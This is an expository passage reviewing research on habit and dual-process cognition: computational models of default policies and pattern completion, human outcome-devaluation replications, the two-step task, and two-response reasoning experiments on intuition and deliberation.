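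Their simulated learner has two policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The control policy, π, chooses what the learner does. The default policy, π₀, is a simplified summary of what the control policy tends to do. Training adjusts both to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[R] − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, measured as the number of bits needed to describe it. L(π | π₀) is the extra information needed to describe the control policy once the default policy is known, and λ sets the weight of these two terms relative to reward. The objective therefore favours high reward, a simple default policy, and few departures from it.

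The Stroop task illustrates how the last term works. People see a colour word in coloured ink, such as RED in blue, and must either read the word or name the ink. The default policy in the simulation learned to respond to the word alone, because word-reading was more frequent in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for RED in blue it gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1. If the task is to name the ink, the control policy might need to give "blue" a probability of 0.95, a departure of about 2.9 bits from the default. If the task is to read the word, giving "red" a probability of 0.95 is a departure of only about 0.02 bits. The simulated learner was slowest where the departure was largest, as people are. Given a choice, it also avoided blocks of trials with many conflicts between word and ink, as people do. The theory explains this avoidance without adding a separate dislike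 of effort.

In the theory of Daw and colleagues, a stored value can take over behaviour. In the theory of Moskovitz and colleagues, the control policy "always has the last word", and the default influences behaviour only because departing from it is penalised. The default learns by copying the control policy, whether or not a reward follows. After long training it mirrors the trained action, which makes the learner slow to give up that action when it no longer controls the reward. Learning by copying resembles the repetition-based habits of *Habits without Values*, and Kevin Miller is an author of both papers.

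The later version of the paper, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024), is more guarded. In a two-stage choice task, the control policy showed planning and the default policy showed model-free learning only under "carefully-chosen" settings. Across much of the range of settings, the patterns were mixed, and either policy could show either pattern. Moskovitz and colleagues count this as support for the theory, since people also show mixed patterns in this task. However, the mixed results mean that the objective alone does not predict a division between planning and habit.

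It is also doubtful whether this counts as one process. The learner has a single objective, but the researchers built it with two networks that had the same inputs and structure, and training decided only how they divided the work. When the researchers disabled the control network in a navigation task, the learner ignored the instruction about where to go and went to its most frequent destination. This is the result one would expect from two separate systems. The simulations do not show that a single network would split itself this way under the same objective.

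### Deliberation as a learned habit

Leibo and colleagues make the boldest claim for a single process. They model an adult as having something like a trained language model in the brain and hold that all behaviour comes from one operation, predictive pattern completion. In their model, a person's next thought or action is a likely continuation of what is already in mind.

An observation o enters a temporary store that they call the global workspace. The network, p, then adds items one at a time, such as a thought or a goal, and each depends on everything already in the workspace. The final item is the action a:

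z₁ ~ p(· | o), z₂ ~ p(· | o, z₁), and so on, up to a ~ p(· | o, z₁, …, z_K)

The symbol "~" means that the item on the left is drawn from the probabilities on the right. The full version also rewords the workspace into a suitable prompt at each step. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory supplies the facts that she is hungry and likes apples, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If her memory also supplies her friend Bob's request to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model contains no number for how much Alice values either fruit. A goal, like Bob's request, is content in the workspace that makes some continuations more likely, so goal-directed action needs no separate process.

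In Leibo and colleagues' theory, fast answers come from short chains of items and slow answers from long ones. A long chain often consists of questions that the person has learned to ask. In one sequence, the person asks what the options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. In another, they ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation. People pick up these sequences from their culture, and practice determines when they use them, so Leibo and colleagues describe deliberation as "a specific, learned habit of thought". Bellini-Leite assigns prediction to Type 1 and the manipulation of symbols to Type 2. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, both types of thinking come from prediction, and step-by-step logic is one of the patterns it can complete.

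Cunningham and Zelazo (2007) developed an earlier form of this idea in their work on how people judge one another. As Leibo and colleagues describe it, Cunningham and Zelazo proposed that quick "implicit" judgments and considered "explicit" ones come from the same network weights and differ in how much time or reflection goes into them. A person can make some judgments with little beyond the first response, but has to retrieve more context for others. In the newer theory, which Cunningham co-authored, the extra reflection consists of further items in the chain.

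### Load, conflict and motivated reasoning

According to the pattern-completion theory, a memory load disrupts long chains more than short ones because a person rehearsing digits has to keep bringing them back into the workspace. Leibo and colleagues cite a study by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007) in which people under load kept their moral judgments but no longer showed the effects of rationalising them. This result is expected if the judgment is a short completion and the justification is a long one.

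They also write that cognitive demand is the length of the chain, which does not quite fit their argument elsewhere that practice can make a long sequence of reasoning steps effortless. If practice has this effect, demand depends on practice as well as length, and load should disrupt long chains only when they are unpractised. This revised prediction fits the result of Economides and colleagues, whose practised participants seemed to keep planning under load.

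The theory treats a feeling of conflict as uncertainty about what comes next. Experiments on conflict detection suggest that people often sense something amiss with an intuitive answer even when they go on to give it. For Leibo and colleagues, this happens when the network gives substantial probability to several incompatible continuations. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, makes the idea precise:

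H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose someone has just read the bat-and-ball problem, and their next response is "10 cents" with probability 0.6, "5 cents" with probability 0.1, or the start of step-by-step working with probability 0.3 (the numbers are invented). The entropy is 0.44 + 0.33 + 0.52, or about 1.3 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. For someone who sees no difficulty, the probabilities might be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of about 0.16 bits. Entropy does not depend on which answer is right. If the first person works through the equations, the probability may end up concentrated on "5 cents", with the same entropy of 0.16 bits as for the person who is confidently wrong.

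In this example, nothing outside the network decides when to deliberate. Starting to work through the problem is one of the possible continuations and has its own probability, so the theory avoids the regress of controllers that Eder and Dignath described. The person will still blurt out "10 cents" 60 percent of the time, despite the conflict. Leibo and colleagues also write that people deliberate in order to resolve the high entropy, but the calculation does not show this, because the probability of starting to work through the problem is 0.3 whether or not the other probabilities conflict. For conflict to prompt deliberation, the network would have to learn from experience that working step by step is a good continuation when the candidates are evenly matched.

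Entropy is also too crude because it counts differences in wording. If the 0.6 probability were split equally between "10 cents" and "ten cents", entropy would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 bits, although the person would feel no more torn. A usable measure would have to group continuations by meaning and count only disagreement between answers.

Motivated reasoning shows how a long chain of reasoning can go wrong. In experiments by Kahan and colleagues, people read a table of results from a fictional study, either about a skin cream or about a ban on guns. Suppose, with invented figures, that crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a ban and in 90 of 100 cities without one. Crime fell in more of the cities with a ban, but in a smaller proportion of them, 67 percent compared with 90 percent. A supporter of the ban may calculate the proportions, dislike the result, and keep thinking until they find an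 objection to the calculation. Leibo and colleagues explain this as the effect of a social identity, stored in the weights, that influences each step. People who are good with numbers can be better at this kind of reasoning because they have more objections to draw on.

On this account, stopping people from thinking further should sometimes make them less biased. Leibo and colleagues present motivated reasoning as a problem for dual-process theories. It is a problem for any theory in which System 2 exists to correct System 1, but Evans and Stanovich no longer tie Type 2 processing to correct answers, so they can accept that careful reasoning may support a prejudice.

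### The divide that remains

The pattern-completion theory has its own division between what is in context (in the workspace, or retrievable into it from memory) and what is in the weights. Leibo and colleagues link context to the hippocampus, which quickly records particular episodes, and the weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly. Argument can change a rule held in context, but only repetition changes the weights. Described this way, context and weights look much like System 2 and System 1, including in their links to separate parts of the brain.

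A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that the two stores never compete, because context has no effect until the network processes it, and the network always has some context to process. Even the longest deliberation consists of completions that depend on the weights. On this view, the information comes from different places, but one process produces both kinds of answer. This contradicts the account of Daw and colleagues, in which two systems each compute a value. It differs much less from the account of Evans and Stanovich, since a long chain needs the workspace in much the same way that Type 2 processing needs working memory.

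The problem returns when the weights and the context conflict. Leibo and colleagues say that the patterns in the weights appear to prevail, and compare this to the way further training changes a language model's behaviour more reliably than an instruction does. Yet in their own example, the context can override the weights. Alice, whose weights encode that plates are inedible, might eat a plate if her memory contained the statement "this plate is edible". Either result may be right in particular cases, but until the theory specifies which cases, it can accommodate both a habit that survives a change in the value of its outcome and one that does not.

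Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory should be preferred because it uses a single mechanism to explain what reward-based theories explain. This claim to simplicity needs the same caution, because their formal model also has a memory search, which picks out the stored item most similar to a query and is a different operation from completing a pattern. The theory begins with adults who have already absorbed a language and a culture, so it does not yet cover the experiments on lever-pressing rats that much of the theory of habit is based on. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so it shows that one process could produce the familiar findings but leaves open whether it does.

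The theory treats deliberation as a chain of quick completions, so a patient who had lost quick completions in general but could still reason through unfamiliar problems in many steps would refute it. Losing a single stored answer would not be enough, since someone who forgets that 6 × 17 is 102 can still work it out. The theory allows the opposite pattern, because damage to the workspace or to memory could impair slow answers and spare quick ones.

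A memory load offers a more practical test. Researchers could compare its effect on two equally unfamiliar problems, one needing a single step of supposition and the other a long series of steps without supposition. The pattern-completion theory predicts that the load will do more damage to performance on the long series. If it did more damage on the single supposition, the length of the chain would not explain why deliberation is vulnerable to load. The evidence would then favour Evans and Stanovich, who hold that deliberation needs working memory because it involves entertaining suppositions.

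## Experiments on habit in animals and people

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome-devaluation test in 1981 with hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters can devalue the food by pairing it with nausea, or by letting the rats eat their fill in the home cage, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. They then test the rats with a lever that no longer delivers food. Moderately trained rats press less if their food has lost its value, but Adams reported in 1982 that extensively trained rats keep pressing. This overtraining effect is the main evidence that repetition turns an action into a habit.

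The effect depends on the training. In these experiments, the rats could make only one response and earn only one food. When Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats a choice between responses during training, the rats stayed goal-directed even after extensive practice, as in the simulations by Daw and colleagues. Adams's work also suggested that habits form more readily when training is spread out. Most experiments on people have offered several responses and limited training to a few sessions.

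### One day of training or three

For years, only one experiment had shown the overtraining effect in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had 31 people lie in a brain scanner and press keys for snacks. One image on the screen meant that a particular key could earn M&Ms, and another that a different key could earn corn chips. People pressed as often as they liked, and a reward became available every 10 seconds on average. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In a final test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

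De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect. The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, were close copies of the original.

| What people did | How the outcome lost its value | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | Researchers removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
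| Pressed keys to win pictures of coins | An announced market crash made some coins cost points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per cue, in the same people |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 64 | One or three days |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or popcorn | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 51 | One or three days |

In all five experiments people responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training never reliably changed this. In the shock experiment, responses fell by an average of 74 percent for the disconnected wrist and 2 percent for the other wrist. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.06), but people with 96 trials per cue were, if anything, more flexible than people with 48. In New York the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times during training and the one-day group 1,897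 times, but the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation. The New York results were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

Small samples don't obviously explain the failures. If the effect were as large as Tricomi and her co-authors found, 16 people would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting it. However, small experiments that succeed tend to overstate the size of an effect, so the true one may be much smaller. The replications also differed from the original in their instructions. De Wit and colleagues told people every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack. In the original experiment, people heard this only on the first day, so the three-day group had last heard it two days before the test. That group may have kept pressing partly because they remembered the instruction less well.

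Pool and colleagues then repeated the experiment at several sites. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, Pool's team again found similar reductions in pressing after one-day and three-day training in their preregistered analysis. The team then ran an unplanned analysis that grouped people by how much they had adjusted, and found that most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted. They concluded that the task creates habits so effectively in one day that further training can add little. Rani Gera and colleagues got much the same results with people in a brain scanner and interpreted them in the same way. Their failure to find a training effect makes it less likely that the scanner's noise and stress had produced the effect in the original study.

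### Whether people still wanted the food

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think it more likely that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned in the test and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish the experiment. Friedel and colleagues, who also used food, had to exclude two of their 18 men from the devaluation task because they refused to eat more but did not rate the food as less pleasant.

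Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money to make the loss of value harder to miss. They had 107 students press keys to earn diamonds and gold bars, which added equally to their pay. One group of 55 completed two blocks of training in a day, and the other 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. The students then saw a message saying that one of the two treasures would reduce their money from then on. They rated how pleasant they found each treasure, then took a test in which they could press freely but saw no rewards.

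Both groups pressed much less for the treasure that now cost them money, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.17). The cluster analysis put 71 students in a group that adjusted strongly and 36 in a group that adjusted less. Of the students with long training, 77 percent were in the first group, compared with 56 percent of those with short training, which is the opposite of what overtraining should do. Most of the 36 still adjusted to some extent. Some of them never pressed for the devalued treasure during the test, but their scores could hardly change because they had pressed so rarely in training.

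Students who rated the devalued treasure lower relative to the other one also changed their pressing more, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker correlations when they reanalysed the snack experiments, 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. These results support their explanation, but they do not show that failed devaluation explains most of the apparent habits. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in rank, and one of 0.20 for about 4 percent, although the real connection may be stronger because ratings are noisy.

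The comparison between money and food is weakened because the researchers did not run a group that ate snacks to fullness alongside the students who played for money. The announcement may also have prompted students to think about what they were doing, which a full stomach does not do. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that other experiments have used explicit instructions and still found an effect of training.

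Failed devaluation would explain why many people keep pressing after either amount of training. It could explain a difference between short and long training only if devaluation worked less well after long training. In their snack experiments, De Wit and colleagues found that people's desire for the devalued snack had fallen equally in the short-training and long-training groups.

### Less time to respond, more time to practise

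Hardwick and colleagues (2019) ran one of the experiments with explicit instructions that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had in mind. People practised four pairings of a cue with a response, either in one session or over four days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the cues. People who had practised for four days mistakenly gave the old response more often than those who had practised for one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Long practice had apparently strengthened the old response, but people could suppress it given enough time. Such a habit might therefore not appear in a snack test without a time limit.

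Hardwick and colleagues changed which response was correct but not the value of the outcome. Their result shows that people can make a practised response before correcting it, which is not quite the same as being insensitive to an outcome's value, the usual definition of habit. Experiments by Luque and colleagues come closer to testing that insensitivity. Under time pressure, people were slower to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value than when it had kept it, and this slowing increased with training.

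Time pressure does not always reveal an effect of training. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) designed a game in which vans and scooters carried hidden ice creams across the screen. Players had 0.6 seconds to press a key if they wanted to collect the ice cream. At any time, two of the four kinds of ice cream earned points and two lost them, so players had to learn which vehicle carried which kind. During training, the right response to each vehicle stayed the same. In the test, some vehicles that players had always responded to now carried ice creams that lost points, and some that they had always ignored now carried ones that earned points.

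Players were less accurate when the right response had changed, although they could say almost perfectly which vehicle carried what. This suggests that practised responses were interfering with their choices. More practice made responses feel more automatic, but it did not measurably increase the interference. In the first experiment, 28 people saw some vehicles 32 times and others 96 times. In the second, 39 people trained for eight days and saw some vehicles 74 times and others 518 times.

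One possible reason for the different results is that the tasks differed. Hardwick's participants had to replace one movement with another, while Watson's had to decide whether to move at all. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite evidence from Du and Haith (2025) that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than starting one. That would also help explain the failures with snacks, since people in those tests only had to stop pressing.

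In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) took the experiment out of the laboratory and removed the time limit by building a phone game that 133 people could open whenever they wanted. Each visit to a distant planet cost one unit of gold and had about a one in three chance of yielding 15. The players' warehouse filled up on the third day for one group and on the tenth for two others, which made any more gold worthless until the next day. They still paid for each visit but could no longer see what they found.

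People with longer training reduced their visits less. In the fitted statistical model, visits fell to about 12 percent of the previous day's level in the three-day group, compared with 23 and 28 percent in the ten-day groups. The game was closer to the rat experiments than most laboratory tasks are, because it had one sequence of actions and one kind of reward, and people practiced it during ordinary life. Its rewards also depended on the number of visits, which should delay habit formation according to Dickinson's theory.

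The experiment by Gera, Barak and Schonberg provides the best evidence for an overtraining effect in people on a standard devaluation test, but the evidence is weak. The statistical model they had planned did not fit the data, and they found the effect with a replacement. Their planned measure of how far each person adjusted was almost the same after short training (0.47 on average) as after long training (0.45). The share of people who stopped visiting altogether did not differ significantly either. People who played more were also better at stopping, although they had repeated the action more often and collected more rewards. Motivation may have helped them pay attention to the state of the warehouse. Another team would need to repeat the experiment with the final analysis fixed in advance.

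### What the two-step task measures

Outcome devaluation tests an action after someone has learned it. The two-step task, which researchers have since also given to language models, tracks learning as it happens. Daw and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2011, and Economides and colleagues later used a task with the same structure. Each first choice leads to its usual pair of images in 70 percent of rounds (a common transition) and to the other pair in 30 percent (a rare one). The chances of a reward drift slowly, so people have to keep learning over about 200 rounds.

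A model-free learner tends to repeat a first choice that led to a reward, whether the transition was common or rare. A model-based learner tends to switch if the reward followed a rare transition. If a rare transition led to no reward, the model-based learner tends to repeat its first choice, because the image it chose usually leads somewhere else. Daw and his co-authors found signs of both strategies in people's choices.

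Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested whether these strategies correspond to habits and goal-directed actions. They had 90 people play two versions of the task online, one for gold coins and one for silver, with only the first choice left to the player. Their statistical model predicts the probability p that someone repeats a choice:

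ln[p / (1 − p)] = 1.05 + 0.68R − 0.01T + 0.08RT

R is 1 after a reward and −1 otherwise, and T is 1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. The term with R alone captures model-free learning, and the term with RT captures model-based learning. The last column of the table shows the equation's probabilities for a typical player.

| Previous round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to | Typical player repeats the choice |
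|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, common transition | stay | stay | 86% |
| Reward, rare transition | stay | switch | 84% |
| No reward, common transition | switch | switch | 57% |
| No reward, rare transition | switch | stay | 61% |

The typical player mostly followed reward and planned only a little. After 200 rounds, players were told that the container for one kind of coin was full, so those coins no longer added to their pay. Every choice cost one cent, so a player who wanted to save money would stop choosing in that version of the task.

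Players who stopped had shown more planning earlier. For a player one standard deviation above average in sensitivity to devaluation, the model gives a 65 percent chance of staying after an unrewarded rare transition and 56 percent after an unrewarded common one. For a player one standard deviation below average, both figures are 58 percent, which shows no sign of planning. The strength of model-free learning was not detectably related to whether players stopped.

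People who continued to pay for worthless coins had therefore planned less, but they were no more model-free. This supports treating model-based planning as a form of goal-directed control, but not treating model-free learning as habit. It also fits the argument in *Habits without Values* that habits do not store reward. However, among the 123 players in the phone experiment who later did the two-step task, the more model-free ones had adjusted better to the full warehouse, and planning made no detectable difference. Gera and colleagues had not planned a firm test of this relation, and suggest that keen players may have scored higher on both measures.

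Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) question whether people mix the two strategies. When they gave people more detailed instructions, choices became mainly model-based, with little if any sign of simple model-free learning. Their simulations also showed that someone who only plans, but misunderstands the task, can appear to mix the two strategies. For example, someone who believes that one of the first images is lucky in itself will be more likely to choose it again after a reward, even if the reward followed a rare transition, and the standard analysis will count this as model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare found evidence that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways.

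Gillan and colleagues guarded against some misunderstanding by requiring players to answer all seven questions on a test correctly before they could play. A player could pass such a test and still believe that some images are lucky. Apparent habits in the two-step task may therefore be deliberate reasoning from a false belief, much as someone who presses for a "devalued" snack may be deliberately trying to get something to eat later.

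### Three readings of a failed devaluation test

When someone keeps responding for an outcome that an experimenter has tried to devalue, the cause may be a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, or the person may still want the outcome because the devaluation failed. The behaviour can be the same in all three cases.

The third possibility is the easiest to check. Researchers can ask each person how much they want the outcome, or let them take it freely. Gillan and colleagues did the latter by giving players four seconds to collect gold and silver coins. An average drop in wanting is not enough evidence, because some people may still want the outcome as much as before.

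A strong habit is hard to tell from weak goal-directed control, as research on obsessive-compulsive disorder shows. In one experiment, which de Wit and colleagues recount, people learned to avoid a shock that was later disconnected. After brief training, patients kept responding no more often than other people, but after longer training they did so more often. The patients may have formed habits faster, or both groups may have formed equally strong habits that the patients were less able to override. In a different task, patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response produced which outcome, but not with their knowledge of which cue called for which response. This points towards weak goal-directed control.

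Comparing different amounts of training can help show whether people fail to adjust to a change in value because of strong habits or weak deliberate reasoning, provided that longer training does not also change their understanding or memory of the instructions. If failures increase with practice alone, stronger habits are a plausible cause. Failures that go with poor working memory suggest weaker deliberate reasoning. In the first experiment by Watson and colleagues, people who did better on a working-memory task adjusted better when an ice cream's value changed (r = −0.51 between memory scores and the loss of accuracy). This comparison included only 26 people, and it does not show whether practised responses were also stronger in some players than in others.

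Passing the test is also ambiguous, since a person with a strong habit may have enough control to suppress it. The experiment by Hardwick and colleagues handles this problem best because it shows what people do before they have time to correct themselves. But it does not establish that the early response and the correction come from separate systems. A single process would make the same errors if it produced its most practised response first and revised it as more information came in.

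## Experiments on intuition and deliberation in people

Researchers who study reasoning use the two-response design to find out which answer comes to mind first, much as Hardwick and colleagues did with practised responses. People answer a problem as fast as they can, then see it again and answer with no time limit. In stricter versions, they must also hold something in memory while giving the first answer, which leaves less working memory for deliberation.

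The design tests a prediction of the default-interventionist theory that Evans and Stanovich defend. The theory predicts that when intuition and logic favour different answers, people who finish with the logical answer usually started with the intuitive one and then corrected it. Older studies showed that people take longer on average to answer such problems correctly, but those people might have deliberated from the start and never considered the wrong answer. Frederick also found the intuitive answer, 10, crossed out beside the correct answer, 5, in the margins of his tests, but Bago and De Neys (2017) object in *Fast logic?* that he did not report how often.

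### Which answer comes first

Bago and De Neys used two kinds of problem. In one, participants judged whether a funny person, chosen at random from a study of 995 accountants and 5 clowns, was more likely to be an accountant or a clown. The stereotype suggests a clown, but the numbers make an accountant far more likely. In the other, participants judged whether a conclusion followed logically, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is believable but does not follow. Each kind also had no-conflict versions, in which the stereotype or belief agreed with the correct answer.

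The researchers ran four experiments with 419 people in total. In the first, they asked people for the first answer that came to mind. In the second, people had three seconds to give that answer. In the third, people had to remember the positions of four dots in a grid until they had given their first answer, and the fourth combined the dots with the time limit. The researchers chose three seconds because a separate group, who only read the problems and clicked on any answer, took an average of 2.9 seconds for one kind of problem and 2.6 for the other.

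The table gives the results for the conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems (clowns and accountants) | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, then right | 30% | 42% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |

Of the correct final answers, 74.8 percent on base-rate problems and 87.6 percent on logic problems had been correct from the start. If correct answers came from correcting a wrong first answer, nearly all of them would be in the "wrong, then right" row. The time limit and the dots did not make it rarer for people to be right both times. Only a minority ended up right, however, and the most common result was still to give the wrong answer twice, as the default-interventionist theory predicts.

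Because each problem had only two options, some people may have guessed the right answer at first. Bago and De Neys reply that people did much better on no-conflict problems and tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next. This shows that not everyone was guessing, but some people may have been. If each first answer was either a guess or the answer suggested by stereotype or belief, guesses would produce all the wrong first answers on no-conflict problems and all the right ones on conflict problems, and the two shares should be about equal. On base-rate problems, 8 percent of first answers were wrong when there was no conflict, and 33 percent were right when there was. On logic problems, the shares were 23 and 46 percent. Guessing could therefore explain only about a quarter of the right first answers on base-rate conflict problems and half of those on logic conflict problems.

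A right first answer may not involve much logic either, because anyone who picks the larger group will get the accountant problem right. The bat-and-ball problem has no such easy shortcut. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used it in seven studies with the same design and again argued that people who solve it often do so intuitively. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* calls this the key finding of the two-response studies but notes that correct final answers are infrequent.

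Some of these intuitions may come from practice. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 bat-and-ball problems. People who learned to avoid the usual mistake were as likely to do so through immediate insight as through careful deliberation. A quick correct answer can therefore depend on earlier learning, perhaps including deliberation, even if the person does not deliberate at the time.

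### Doubt about a wrong answer

Researchers measure conflict detection, people's sense that something is wrong with the answer they are giving, by comparing responses to conflict and no-conflict versions of the same problem. In experiments that asked for a single answer, people who got conflict problems wrong took longer and felt less confident on them than on no-conflict problems. Handley and colleagues found a related effect when they asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. People were slower and made more mistakes when believability and logic conflicted, even though the task required no logic.

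Bago and De Neys asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They compared confidence in first answers to conflict problems with confidence on no-conflict problems that people had answered correctly both times. On base-rate problems, confidence was 5.6 points lower when people were wrong both times, 6.6 points lower when they were right both times, and about 21 points lower when they started with the right answer and then abandoned it. People who changed their answer in either direction also spent longer on the second attempt. Results were similar on the logic problems, except that the drop in confidence for people who were wrong both times was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Conflict had no consistent effect on how long people took to give their first answer.

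Bago and De Neys conclude that both answers usually come to mind, and that people reconsider when the two are closely matched. However, confidence would also drop by an average of 5.6 points if it fell by 28 points on one problem in five and not at all on the rest. The ratings show that some people who give the wrong answer have doubts, but not that nearly all of them do. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues looked for earlier signs of conflict by recording the brain's electrical activity during base-rate problems, and report that sensitivity to conflict begins early.

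Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a slow system corrects a fast one. If people can give the logical answer immediately, they do not need slow processing to produce it. If people who never give that answer still lose confidence, their fast processing must have responded in some way to the problem's logic. Deliberation may still improve answers, since on base-rate problems people changed their answers from wrong to right about three times as often as from right to wrong.

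### De Neys's model of competing intuitions

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that many dual-process theories mistakenly assume that intuition can't produce certain answers that deliberation can. He calls this assumption exclusivity. For example, an influential theory of moral judgment holds that people need deliberation to accept harming one person to save five. Some theories of cooperation hold that people share intuitively and become selfish when they deliberate, while others hold the reverse. De Neys finds little support for exclusivity in any of these fields. He cites a meta-analysis by Rand in which limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition increased cooperative choices by only 3.1 percent on average.

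Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain why people start deliberating. If only deliberation could produce the logical answer, a person would have to deliberate before noticing that this answer conflicted with their intuition, so the conflict could not be what prompted them to deliberate. To solve this, De Neys proposes that intuition can produce both answers, each with its own strength. The closer the strengths, the more uncertain the person feels. Deliberation starts when uncertainty rises above a threshold and stops when it falls back below.

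Suppose that "10 cents" comes to mind with a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" with a strength of 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The gap is wide, so the person answers 10 cents. If the strengths are 0.55 and 0.45, the person feels uncertain and starts to work through the problem. If the algebra raises "5 cents" to 0.9, the uncertainty fades and they stop. They would also stop if a bad argument raised "10 cents" to 0.9, because in the model deliberation ends when the person feels sure, whether or not they are right. Uncertainty here depends on how evenly matched the candidate answers are, as does the entropy measure in the pattern-completion theory.

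In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, one of 34 commentaries published with De Neys's article, Newman and Thompson (2023) agree with him that people probably monitor their thinking without using working memory. But they reject his claim that the leading explanations of switching depend on exclusivity. They point out that the feeling of rightness, which Evans and Stanovich also use to explain when people think further, can accompany any answer, right or wrong, so this explanation does not require that intuition be unable to produce the logical answer. If they are right, a serious alternative to De Neys's model fits the same two-response results.

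Another commentary distinguishes producing an answer from selecting it. Intuition might bring both answers to mind but always select the same one, leaving the other for deliberation to select. The strict version is hard to reconcile with the results of Bago and De Neys, since people selected the right answer first on 33 percent of base-rate conflict problems, even after allowing for some guesses. A looser version, in which intuition only favours the stereotype, fits the results well, but anyone who accepts it already agrees with most of what De Neys wants to establish.

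A third commentary draws on research into how children understand other people's beliefs. In De Neys's model, slow thinking begins only when fast processes produce conflicting answers and the person feels uncertain. The commentators argue that some children reach a slow judgment that differs from their fast response without feeling uncertain. De Neys's article contains a partial answer, because he limits his case against exclusivity to the standard problems in research on logic, morality and cooperation. The evidence from children could show that deliberation has other triggers without showing that intuition cannot produce logical answers to those problems.

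De Neys says that his criticisms apply equally to one-process and two-process theories, and that which theory is right is a separate question. He does not present his model as an argument for two processes.

### Looking for a second variable

Psychologists have often argued for two processes by finding a dissociation, where a change in conditions affects two kinds of performance differently. For example, when people judge an argument under time pressure, their judgments shift from logic towards belief. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reply that a single variable, such as how strong the argument seems, could produce the same result. Acceptance rates must stay between 0 and 100 percent, so equal changes in apparent strength need not produce equal changes in acceptance.

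They recommend a method called state-trace analysis, which assumes only that a stronger argument is never less acceptable than a weaker one. If one variable explains judgments both with and without a time limit, the arguments should rank in the same order in both conditions, and plotting one condition against the other should give a single rising curve. The table shows two possible results, with invented acceptance rates.

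| Argument | Under time pressure | No limit, result A | No limit, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Invalid, believable | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Valid, believable | 85% | 90% | 90% |

In both results, validity matters more and believability less when people have unlimited time. A standard statistical analysis could show a dissociation in either case. But a single variable can explain only result A, because there the four arguments stay in the same order as under time pressure, whereas in result B the two middle arguments change places.

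Stephens and her co-authors applied this test to data from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two types of processing. Most of those papers did not report how much scores varied between people, so the team had to assume a standard deviation. With a low value of 0.10, six of 16 tests rejected the single variable. With 0.20 or 0.30, none did. In comparable studies, the average standard deviation was between 0.15 and 0.25. The data therefore provide much weaker evidence for two processes than the original analyses suggested. They do not establish a single process, because a small experiment can easily miss a real change of order.

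Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, used a related method to compare deductive judgments, about whether a conclusion must be true, with inductive ones, about whether it is plausible. Dual-process theorists often link deduction to Type 2 processing and induction to Type 1. In the researchers' models, people accept an argument if its strength exceeds a cut-off. Some models measure strength on one scale and others on two. The researchers rejected every two-scale model that was specific enough to test. The only testable model that fit all three of their data sets had one scale, with separate cut-offs for the two kinds of judgment.

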